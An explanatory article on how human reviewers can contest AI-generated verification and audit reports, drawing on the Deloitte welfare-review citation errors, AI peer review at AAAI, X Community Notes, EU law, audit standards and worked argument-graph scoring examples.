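# Human contestability of AI-generated verification and audit reports

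## What AI-generated verification and audit reports contain

A verification or audit report states whether something is true, compliant or sound, and gives reasons and evidence. Accountants, fact-checkers, government reviewers and scientific referees have long written such reports, and AI systems now write some of them wholly or mainly. A reviewer still has to examine an AI-written report before others rely on it, and needs to be able to object to the specific part that is wrong and get it changed. A report's contestability is the degree to which the report and the process around it allow this.

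### The Deloitte review of 2025

In a well-documented Australian case, consultants wrote most of a report and used AI tools for only some of the work. This makes it a borderline example of an AI-generated report, but much of the correspondence about it is public.

In December 2024 the federal employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates welfare penalties such as pauses in unemployment payments. Deloitte was to compare the system's code with legislation and policy, and give independent assurance about how the system operated. The firm delivered a statement of assurance dated 18 June 2025 and a final report dated 4 July. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) puts the fee at A$440,000. Press accounts usually date the report's publication to July, but the department,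 as quoted by the news site Region, gave the date as 14 August.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the first error when he recognised a name. The report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book Rudge had never heard of, whose title lay outside her field, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. On 22 August a journalist sent the government a list of suspect references. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released letters containing the list. Crawford had confirmed that two books under her name did not exist, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. An article by Terry Carney was real but had the wrong title. According to the complaint, Deloitte had also cited it to support a principle of software design,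 although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

A second query came five days later. The report quoted a "Justice Davis" at paragraphs 25 and 26 of the orders in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on automated welfare debts. The judge's name is Davies, and the orders contain neither those paragraphs nor the quotation. The case number it cited belonged to an unrelated migration dispute.

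Staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations checked this report before it went out. Emails the department released show that on 1 July they sent Deloitte twelve corrections to the footnotes and layout. Nine were about broken links and three were about page numbers, but none were about whether a cited work existed. The same release includes a later table that rates each reference "Accurate" or "Review required", though the ratings are not always consistent. One article by Mireille Hildebrandt, cited twice in identical words, is rated "Review required" at footnote 73 and "Accurate" at footnote 81.

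In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance has since released, Deloitte said its team had used a generative AI tool, with the client's consent, to help analyse the system's code. After the review, the team had also used AI tools to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations. Staff checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The employment department replied that nobody had told it AI had caused the errors, and it demanded repayment of the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, which Deloitte agreed to repay.

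The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations received a corrected report on 26 September, in which Deloitte had repaired the citations, revised the Amato summary and added a disclosure about the AI tool used on the technical work. On its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page, the department described "a small number of corrections", but Tadros and Karp found that more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes had been deleted. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department replaced the report with another corrected version on 3 February 2026.

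The recommendations stayed the same throughout, and Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. Rudge told Tadros and Karp that the recommendations could no longer be trusted because an AI had done the core analysis. Deloitte's partial answer is that the false citations came from formatting work at the end, so they are not evidence that the code analysis was wrong. Rudge's other objection is harder to answer. In Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, Rudge observed that several new references had replaced each false one, which suggests that the original claims had never rested on any particular source. The department's table partly supports this. For the nonexistent Adams article on social security, it lists as Deloitte's reference a real Adams article about the structure of the federal information commissioner's office.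 Such a replacement corrects the citation but leaves open whether any source supports the claim in the text.

Similar errors have turned up elsewhere. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that a Deloitte health report for a Canadian province cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. In October 2026 Western Australia demanded a refund for a Deloitte study of university mergers. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, writes that the study also contained invented references and gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when they add up to A$659 million. The government again said it had been told that the findings were unaffected.

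### The parts of a report

In an invented example that later sections reuse, a company asks an AI system to check the claim "the supplier tested every batch in March". This claim is the question. The evidence is the supplier's test log and the certificates that came with the batches. The system draws two findings (separately stated results) from this evidence: the log has an entry for every batch, and two batches share a certificate number.

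The reasons connect the findings to the claim. The complete log supports the claim. The shared number counts against it, because a certificate normally belongs to one batch and the second batch may never have been sent for testing. A typing mistake would explain the number equally well. The report may then state a confidence level, as a percentage or in words, and ends with a verdict, the overall conclusion on whether the claim holds. A reviewer might accept both findings and still reject the verdict, for instance because the report gave too little weight to the shared certificate.

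Real reports emphasise different parts. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) presents PROVE, a tool that checks the tables in clinical-trial reports and produces detailed findings. Each finding records what the tool checked, the value it observed, the value or relationship it expected, and where the problem appears in the documents, so a reviewer can go straight to the table cell and redo the calculation.

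Confidence scores need more care, because a precise number can be based on little evidence. *Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a company will have to restate its accounts. It uses three components, which separately process management's commentary, financial ratios, and the matters that the auditors singled out as difficult. Each component gives a probability and an uncertainty score calculated from that probability alone. The score is highest when the probability is one half and falls to zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so a component that is badly wrong but gives an extreme probability will show almost no uncertainty. Comparing the components helps somewhat. When all three pointed to low risk, 5% of the companies restated their accounts, but when all three pointed to high risk, still only 52% did.

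The uses of such reports are varied:

- In fact-checking, AI systems draft short notes that add context to misleading posts on the social network X, and users' ratings decide which notes appear.
- In financial audit, they estimate the risk of misstatement in a company's accounts, as the system of Wang and colleagues does.
- A policy audit tests whether a public programme works as law and policy require, which was Deloitte's task in Australia.
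- Checks of research claims look for errors in a paper's methods, mathematics and use of earlier work.
- Audits of AI systems test whether deployed systems remain reliable, safe and lawful, and Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that the auditors range from a developer's own staff, who can inspect the model's internals, to outside researchers, who see only inputs and outputs.

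### How an AI system produces one

Most of these systems use a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a given text plausibly. The false citations arise because a footnote with a real scholar, a real publisher and a likely title is plausible whether or not the book exists. One remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a document collection or the web and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, so that the model can base its output on them.

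An agent is a language model that software runs repeatedly with tools such as web search or a code interpreter, so that the result of one step shapes the next. Several agents with different tasks can work as a team. The term is used loosely, though. Wang and colleagues, for example, call their three statistical classifiers "agents". Many models also generate written reasoning, which is intermediate text in which they work through a problem before giving the answer. A reader can follow this text, but it may not match what determined the answer.

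*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest deployment of AI review in research, in which an AI system reviewed every paper that entered full review for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Software first converted each paper to plain text. The model then assessed the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to test the mathematics when assessing evaluations and correctness, and search the literature when assessing significance. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. After a second automated check, a person inspected the problems it had flagged. The finished review listed strengths, weaknesses and references but gave no score or recommendation,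 leaving the verdict to people.

Each stage received the results of all earlier ones. This makes the review coherent, but an error in reading a table at an early stage can carry through to the final text, which is all a reader sees. The organisers did save the intermediate outputs so that people could audit them.

Lu and colleagues divide the work differently in their tool, PROVE. The language model only interprets wording, for example by recognising that two different row labels mean the same thing, and ordinary programmed rules do all the arithmetic. They tested the tool on ten simulated cancer-trial packages, each with 15 planted errors. When the table labels departed from the expected vocabulary, the best version without a language model found 59% of the errors and the version with one found 99%. The rules covered every kind of planted error, so the test did not measure how well the tool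 handles unforeseen mistakes.

People can also give feedback while the text is being written. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this process for collaborative notes on X, where a language model drafts a note after someone flags a post, contributors rate the draft, and the system updates it in response.

### Why review is hard

AI systems produce reports faster than people can read them. The AAAI system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for less than a dollar each. The conference had recruited more than 28,000 people for its committees to keep up with submissions, nearly three times as many as the year before.

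Human attention already limits Community Notes on X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the service, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear as helpful, and that 54% of the notes still awaiting a decision have fewer. In June 2026, a single AI writer that they built produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that users rated helpful enough to show. To conserve ratings, it discards weak drafts before anyone sees them and deletes notes that are doing badly. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers.

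Speed matters more because, in some subjects, many reviewers no longer know better than the system. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that an AI note writer on X had a larger share of its notes rated helpful than 84.7% of individual human writers did. Human notes taken together still did better, with 18% rated helpful against 13% of the AI's, presumably because the best writers contribute a large part of the total. Lu and colleagues gave seven biostatisticians one simulated trial package each, with at least 15 minutes to review it and encouragement to spend up to 45 more. The biostatisticians found fewer of the planted errors than PROVE did, and often flagged a suspicious-looking value near the wrong one. They would surely have done better with a few days and a full independent reprogramming of the tables, but reviewers seldom get that.

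In peer review, Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The widest gap was in identifying technical errors. The respondents had chosen to take part, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. Human review is also an inconsistent standard of comparison. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment at another large conference, NeurIPS, which showed that whether a paper is accepted depends a good deal on which reviewers it gets.

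Respondents to the same survey judged the AI reviews more likely than human ones to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. A committee member who disagrees with such a review therefore has to check the disputed point in the paper itself, rather than rely on whether AI or human reviewers are generally better judges.

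## What it means for a report to be open to challenge

A committee member who checks a disputed point and finds that the AI review got it wrong still needs a way to have the review corrected. Research on contestability is about this step, but most of it concerns people affected by an algorithm's decision, such as loan applicants and benefit claimants. The idea needs some adapting to fit a reviewer who reads a report before anyone relies on it.

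### Where the idea comes from

In 2017 Hirsch and colleagues proposed contestability as a design principle while working on a system that evaluates psychotherapists. They feared that its output might serve "as a blunt assessment tool", and wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and record their disagreement. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists the team's four suggested strategies: testing the model to make it more accurate, making its output legible and traceable, training users, and continuing to monitor the system for wider faults. The therapist was both an expert in the subject and the person under assessment, but later writers mostly focused on the role of the person under assessment.

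The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Almada (2019) argued that appealing after a decision is not enough to protect them, and that developers should build the possibility of challenge into the system ("contestability by design"). Almada also argued that developers should involve a representative sample of the people the system will affect, which should also reduce the number of decisions anyone needs to contest.

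Lyons and colleagues examined what organisations understood by contestability, using submissions on an AI ethics framework that the Australian government proposed in 2019. The framework made contestability a separate principle, and 65 of the 116 published submissions mentioned it. Respondents disagreed about whether it was an end in itself or a means to fairness and accountability. Most had in mind the existing procedures for challenging human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an ombudsman or a court. Some respondents from the health sector, however, considered how clinicians could contest a system's output within the system. A clinician who does this resembles the reviewer of a report much more than a patient who appeals does. The submissions came mainly from universities and companies, so they are poor evidence of what the public wants.

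Henin and Le Métayer (2022) distinguished explanation from justification. An explanation describes how a system reached its decision, while a justification shows that the decision is right by some standard outside the system. A contestation is an argument that the decision fails that standard.

Alfrink and colleagues' *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) explored designs that would make city governments' public AI "open and responsive to dispute". It points out that most research covers individual appeals or early participation in development, and neglects the choices that developers make later. Alfrink's team also interviewed civil servants in Amsterdam. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a paper on public defenders who face AI evidence in court, concludes from those interviews that citizens may struggle to understand a model's performance figures, and so may be unable to use the channels the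 city provides.

In January 2024 Steven Bellovin, Jim Dempsey, Ece Kamar and Susan Landau held a two-day workshop on contesting decisions that US agencies make with automated systems. President Biden's executive order on AI had raised the subject a few months earlier, and the workshop report, *Challenging the Machine* (2024), aimed to turn the order's aspirations into guidance agencies could act on. One participant, who has severe physical disabilities, described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessment of people's needs. The organisers made 17 recommendations. According to the selection published in Lawfare, people need notice they can understand and act on, and must be able to present relevant factors that the automated process left out. Agencies should also test the means of challenge with realistic cases before deployment, and contractors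 should not be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrecy. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the organisers had based their case mainly on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which the revocation did not affect.

### What is challenged, by whom and how

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, sort this literature along three dimensions:

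- *What people contest* may be a system's design, training data, inputs or outputs, or the system as a whole.
- *Who contests* may be the person affected, a representative, a group acting together, a subject expert or a regulator. Every work they found assumes a human challenger, though they see no reason why another AI system could not do it.
- *The method* may be participation in design, third-party oversight, logs of what the system did, or explanations of its output.

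They then reduce the targets to three and illustrate them with a loan system. Under its rules, someone with a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, and only continuously employed people get a loan. An applicant who is refused because they took parental leave can contest the refusal, or can contest the reasoning by objecting to the use of the first rule in cases of parental leave. A regulator can contest the model by objecting to that rule for everyone.

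The supplier example has the same targets. Suppose the AI system concludes that the supplier did not test every batch in March, because two batches share a certificate number. A reviewer can object to that verdict, to the inference from a shared number to an untested batch, or to the system's general practice of treating every repeated number as a missing test. Only an objection to the general practice would also change next month's report.

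Explanation is one of four things that Leofante and colleagues think a contestable system needs. The challenger must also have grounds for the objection, such as a letter from the employer about the career break. The two sides need a way to exchange explanations and objections, and the system must be able to revise its decisions when an objection succeeds. Leofante and colleagues propose argument graphs for this.

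Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, offer a formal definition. Take an AI system A that turns an input x into a decision d. Each stakeholder s has certain capabilities, P(s), and receives an explanation E(d), and C is the set of challenges that the process allows. The definition has three parts:

- *Explanation-level contestability* holds if, for every decision and every stakeholder, the explanation leads to some challenge in C that this stakeholder is capable of making.
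- *System-level contestability* holds if every stakeholder has at least one input for which a challenge to the decision succeeds. Success means that the system corrects the decision or that the challenge changes the system, for instance through a model update.
- *Aggregate contestability* is the weighted sum α × (explanation level) + β × (system level) + γ × (lowest success rate), where the last term is the success rate of whichever stakeholder does worst.

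Using the lowest rate is a good idea. If specialists win 80% of their challenges and lay people win none, the third term is zero, however many specialists there are. But the system-level condition is much weaker than it looks, because a system could correct one decision for each stakeholder, reject all other challenges, and still satisfy it.

There is a more serious problem for reports. Nothing in these formulas asks whether the challenge was right. A system that gave way to every objection would have a success rate of 100% and score very well, yet its reports would be worthless, since any reviewer with a mistaken hunch could overturn a correct verdict. The definition of a report's contestability therefore has to refer to *sound* objections. (Moreira and colleagues also provide a questionnaire for scoring real systems, which uses other criteria.)

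An AI system can be contestable in two ways. If it is contestable by design, people can inspect the model's logic and dispute its components directly. If the model is opaque, they depend on approximate explanations, outside audits and appeals. An AI-written report is an awkward mixture of the two, because the reviewer can read and edit every sentence but has no access to the process that produced it.

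### Five conditions

A report is open to challenge if a reviewer can see a reason for the result, can point to the part that is wrong, gets an answer, can change the outcome, and leaves a record. We can test whether each condition is needed by removing it and seeing what goes wrong. Suppose the supplier tested every batch, but the report wrongly finds against it because a clerk mistyped one certificate number.

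**A visible reason.** If a report contains only a verdict and a reject button, the reviewer has complete control over the outcome, but nothing in the report helps them decide when to reject it. If the system produces a second report after a rejection, it may well repeat the mistake. Leofante and colleagues note that a person can contest an output without any explanation, as when a loan applicant simply disputes a refusal. A reviewer who happened to have telephoned the testing laboratory could likewise dispute the verdict. Without visible reasons, however, a challenge depends on what the reviewer happens to know from elsewhere.

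**A way to point to the error.** Suppose the reviewer can now see the reasons but has only one comment box for the whole report. If they write "this looks like a typing mistake", the system might delete the finding about the shared number, which is true. The mistake is in the inference from that finding to the verdict, so the reviewer needs to be able to mark that inference. The reviewer also needs to be able to object to omissions. If the system never requested the laboratory's own records, the report has no false sentence to mark. The workshop's recommendation about factors that the automated process left out covers the same problem for benefit claimants.

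Objections to a report need an answer. Lyons and colleagues describe Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against moderation decisions. Many of the 230 ran into difficulties. Often they had no instructions for appealing, and some complained that the platform never responded. People who hear nothing cannot tell whether anyone considered their objection. An answer also protects a sound report from a mistaken reviewer. If the laboratory had no record of the second batch, the typing-mistake theory would be wrong and the verdict should stand. The answer must also address the objection. Deloitte, for example, repaired its citations but left the broader doubt about its sources unanswered.

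**Power over the outcome.** A report is open to challenge only if a valid objection can change its verdict. Suppose a report sets out every finding, source and inference clearly and truthfully. The reviewer spots a mistyped number, the laboratory confirms the error, and the system acknowledges that the objection is correct. But the verdict doesn't change, because the software set it before the review began. The reviewer understands exactly why the company is about to penalise an honest supplier but can't prevent it.

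A report open to challenge also needs a **record** of challenges and corrections. Unlike the other conditions, this one isn't needed to correct a single report. But without a record, the system may draw the same inference again next month, and a manager who reads the corrected version cannot tell that anyone questioned it. Moreira and colleagues count the analysis of past challenges among the main purposes of contestability, since patterns in them can reveal blind spots. The record also has to be accurate about the size of a change. The Australian employment department played down the size of the corrections to the Deloitte report when it described them.

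All five conditions depend on who the reviewer is. A statistician with a free afternoon can find an error that a manager with ten minutes and forty reports to review cannot, even if both have the same documents and interface. Moreira and colleagues account for this by treating explanation-level contestability as relative to a person's capabilities. An organisation assessing its own process should therefore consider the reviewers it actually has and the time it gives them.

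### Why an explanation is not enough

Many designers of AI systems concentrate on explanation, and there is a plausible argument for doing so:

1. To challenge a verdict, a reviewer needs to know the reasons for it.
2. A good explanation supplies those reasons.
3. A reviewer who knows the reasons can find out what is wrong with them.
4. A reviewer who can show what is wrong can get the verdict changed.
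5. Therefore a good explanation is enough for contestation.

The first premise is true except when the reviewer independently knows the answer. The second is true only if the system's stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. That is far from certain with language models, but we can accept the premise for the sake of argument.

The third premise is doubtful. Even a perfect explanation covers only what the system took into account, so it may not mention laboratory records that the system never requested. It also doesn't show whether the standard was right, as Henin and Le Métayer's distinction implies. Leofante and colleagues criticize counterfactual explanations, which describe what a person would have to change to get a different result, on similar grounds. "You would have received the loan if you had taken no career breaks" assumes that the refusal was correct. Such explanations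 also provide no opportunity for follow-up questions.

But the fourth premise would be false even if the first three were true. In the example of the fully explained report with a fixed verdict, the reviewer knows the reasons and has proved the error, but the verdict does not change. The power to change a verdict comes from software permissions, contracts, office rules or law, and a better explanation cannot create it.

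Publicity can sometimes force a change when no procedure exists, and a defender of explanation could cite the Deloitte case as an example. Chris Rudge had no role in the review and no formal way to challenge the report, but a published text with footnotes was enough for him to set the corrections in motion. This worked because the client was a government department that could demand corrections and money, and because newspapers were interested. It also worked only after publication, and few internal audit reports will attract that kind of attention.

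Transparency, meaning access to a system's data, code or logs, has the same limitation and may not even give reviewers reasons they can follow. Bellovin, Dempsey and colleagues accept that contestability requires meaningful explanations but say it is "more than just transparency, interpretability, or explanation". Moreira and colleagues argue that contestability and explanation depend on each other, because a challenge without an explanation is arbitrary and an explanation that nobody can act on is passive information.

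### Approval before use and appeal afterwards

A human signature on an AI report can mean little, though organisations often describe it as oversight. Landau and Dempsey (2024) give an example in *Challenging the Machine*. A federal programme guarantees loans only for people with credit scores above 580. An automated system gives an applicant a score of exactly 580, and a loan officer reads the score and refuses the application. The officer made the final decision, but the algorithm's score had already determined it. Landau and Dempsey conclude that agencies must also make systems that only support decisions contestable.

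The officer could say yes or no, but had no reasons for the score and no way to dispute it. Approval of an AI report can mean just as little. A reviewer who can only accept or reject the whole report will tend to accept it if most of it is right, even when it contains a false finding.

A reviewer works for the organisation that will use the report or for an outside checker, and can prevent harm altogether by challenging the report before anyone relies on it. Someone who appeals has usually suffered the effects already and may struggle to learn that a report exists, but often knows things the reviewer does not. The supplier could say at once that a clerk had mistyped the certificate number, whereas the reviewer would first have to suspect the error.

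So neither a good appeals process nor a good review can make up for weakness in the other. KPMG's Future AI Forum, in its submission to the Australian consultation, objected to leaving the burden of contest "solely with victims". A reviewer can take on some of that burden, but only for errors visible from inside the organisation.

### What law and professional standards require

The law mostly protects people who appeal. In the United States, the due process clause requires the government to notify people in terms they can understand and let them object before it deprives them of certain benefits or liberties. This protects a disabled person whose care an agency reduces based on an automated assessment, but not someone whose paper an AI system has reviewed for a private conference.

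In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where consent or a contract permits such a decision, Article 22(3) guarantees the person at least the right "to obtain human intervention", to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues found that official guidance suggests an internal review but leaves open how the organisation should carry it out.

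Two features of the article limit its use for AI-written reports. It protects only individuals, so the supplier in the example, a company, has no claim under it. And a report normally goes to a human who makes the decision, so the decision does not seem to be "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the second limitation in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that the agency's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same logic, an AI report about a person might count as a decision if the reviewer almost always follows it. But the court was ruling on a score, and it is uncertain how far its reasoning extends to a long document with several findings.

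Article 22 may also change. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warned that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then seemed to back away from this change, which EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported was missing from a draft of their first compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. Four days later, Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The existing wording therefore remains the law.

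The EU's AI Act comes closer to the reviewer's situation. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to over-relying on it, and disregard, override or reverse it. This gives overseers power over the outcome and some help understanding the reasons for it. The article does not require anyone to answer an overseer's objection, and a system that only lets overseers discard an entire report would seem to comply.

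These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Many AI-written reports will never come under Article 14. Annex III covers areas such as employment, essential services, policing and justice, so a note on a social media post or a check of a supplier's log would normally fall outside it. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, describes an exemption even within those areas for systems that pose no significant risk and only perform a preparatory task for an assessment. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. A seller of a report-writing tool can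 easily describe its reports as preparation for a human's judgement, but the accuracy of that description depends on how often the human departs from them.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page contains no right to contest the decision. It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before December 2027. By the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

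Article 86 covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output, but the GDPR's right to contest covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a person refuses an application after genuinely considering an AI report, the applicant may therefore be entitled to an explanation but have no right under either provision to challenge the refusal. Any such right would have to come from other law, such as a national right to appeal against official decisions.

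Professional standards help the reviewer more. The International Standards on Auditing, which govern financial audits in many countries, require auditors to obtain sufficient and appropriate evidence (ISA 500). ISA 230 requires documentation that allows an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work, the evidence, the conclusions and the significant judgements behind them. If auditors find information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter, they must document how they dealt with it. This would apply to a shared certificate number if it mattered enough. Under ISA 220, the partner in charge may not date the audit report until the team has resolved any differences of opinion, and must ensure that the team documents the result.

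Together these rules nearly meet all five conditions, but they apply to financial audits and not to fact-checks, peer reviews or most policy reviews. They also assume that a person made the judgements and can answer questions about them. When a language model has drafted a conclusion, an experienced auditor may understand the written reasons for it even though they had little to do with how the model reached it. ISA 230 does not require auditors to keep superseded drafts, so if a reviewer rejects an AI system's finding and the system writes a new version, the firm might treat the first version as a discarded draft and keep no record of the challenge.

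## Argument graphs that a reviewer can edit

An argument graph keeps each argument separate and shows which others it supports or attacks. A reviewer who disputes one inference can therefore see what depends on it, whereas in an ordinary report they would have to work that out from the prose. If a formula computes the verdict from the graph, the reviewer can correct a single argument and see at once whether the verdict changes. Leofante and colleagues recommended such graphs for contestable AI, and several teams have built tools that let people edit them.

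### From attacks to scores

Phan Minh Dung introduced the simplest kind of argument graph in 1995. It contains only arguments and attacks between them, and the pattern of attacks alone determines which arguments to accept.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another or itself. The set *defends* an argument if, for each attacker of that argument, something in the set attacks the attacker. The *grounded extension* is a cautious choice of which arguments to accept. For a small graph, anyone can find it by hand by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding every argument that the set so far defends, and repeating until nothing is left to add.

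Suppose one argument, the shared certificate number, attacks the claim that the supplier tested every batch, and another, the clerk's typing mistake, attacks the shared number. Nothing attacks the typing mistake, so it is accepted first. It defends the claim by attacking the shared number, so the claim is accepted next and the shared number is rejected. If the reviewer deletes the typing mistake, nothing attacks the shared number, so it is accepted and the claim is rejected.

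Evidence is rarely so one-sided. If a missed test and a typing mistake are rival explanations of the shared number, they attack each other, and the grounded extension is empty because every argument now has an attacker. A less cautious rule accepts any *admissible* set, which *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) describes as a set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together counter-attack any outside argument that attacks them. The reviewer can then accept either the typing mistake together with the claim, or the missed test alone. The graph cannot determine which is correct, but it shows the reviewer which question to ask the laboratory.

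Dung's graphs have no natural place for the test log, which supports the claim and attacks nothing. In 2005, Claudette Cayrol and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex added support links, which made the graphs *bipolar*. Because arguments also differ in weight, a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) gives each one a base score between 0 and 1. A formula then calculates an argument's strength from its base score and the strengths of its supporters and attackers.

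### The arithmetic of a verdict

The best-known formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, later used it to check claims. Take an argument with base score v₀, attackers of strength a₁ to aₙ and supporters of strength s₁ to sₘ. The formula first combines each side into one number:

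vₐ = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

vₛ = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₘ)

A side with no arguments counts as 0. Each bracket is 1 minus an argument's strength, so every extra argument shrinks the product and brings the total closer to 1 without passing it. For example, two supporting arguments of strength 0.8 combine to 0.96.

The formula then moves the base score towards whichever side is stronger:

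- If vₛ = vₐ, the strength is v₀.
- If vₛ > vₐ, the strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ).
- If vₐ > vₛ, the strength is v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ).

The term (1 − v₀) is the distance from the base score up to 1, and v₀ is the distance down to 0, so the result always stays between 0 and 1. Arguments with no supporters or attackers have strengths equal to their base scores. The calculation starts with these arguments and works towards the claim.

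In the supplier example, let the claim start at a neutral 0.5. The complete test log supports it with a score of 0.8, and the shared certificate number attacks it with a score of 0.6. The supporting side is ahead by 0.2, so the claim's strength is

0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.60.

With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict is that the supplier tested every batch. Now suppose the reviewer learns that staff filled in the log from memory at the end of the month, and lowers its score to 0.5. The attacking side is then ahead by 0.1:

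0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.45.

The verdict flips. A different reviewer might trust the log and leave it at 0.8, but object to the certificate argument by adding that a clerk may have mistyped the number, with a score of 0.5. This weakens the attacker first, to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The claim then rises to

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75.

Neither reviewer needs access to the language model, and anyone can check the result with a pocket calculator.

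The strengths depend on the formula. A common alternative, quadratic energy, subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' total to get E, and sets the strength to v₀ + (1 − v₀)h(E) − v₀h(−E), where h(x) is x²/(1 + x²) for positive x and 0 otherwise. For the same three graphs, it gives strengths of about 0.52, 0.495 and 0.55. The verdicts are the same, but the case looks much closer, so a strength of 0.60 does not mean a 60% probability.

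Even the threshold for calling a claim true is a choice. A claim that starts at 0.5 ends at exactly 0.5 if its supporter and attacker are equally strong. Freedman's team requires a strength above 0.5 for "true", while Han and colleagues accept 0.5 itself, so the two systems would give opposite verdicts on the same graph.

### Argumentative language models

Someone has to supply the arguments and scores. Freedman and colleagues had a language model do it, in a method they call argumentative LLMs (an LLM is a large language model):

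1. The model writes a short argument for the claim and another against it, or replies that it has no convincing one to offer. In the deeper version, it also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of these, which makes seven arguments with the claim.
2. In response to a separate prompt, the model gives each argument a score from 0% to 100% for how valid and relevant it is. The claim itself starts either at 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
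3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength. The language model has no part in this step, so the verdict follows exactly from the graph. (Whether the graph contains the model's real grounds is a separate question.)

The experiments used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set concerned common misconceptions, another required several steps of reasoning, and the third came from medical examinations. Freedman's team compared their method with a direct question, a request for a confidence score, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The seven main models were mostly small and are now long out of date, such as Mistral 7B. The team also ran the larger GPT-4o on the medical claims. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct verdicts, for graphs with one supporter and one attacker.

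| Model and claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | Confidence score alone | Graph, claim starts at model's confidence | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, misconceptions | 77 | 76 | 77 | 81 | 72 |
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 79 | 81 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77 | 75 | 74 | 74 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74 | 72 | 71 | 71 | 62 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85 | 85 | 82 | 83 | 74 |

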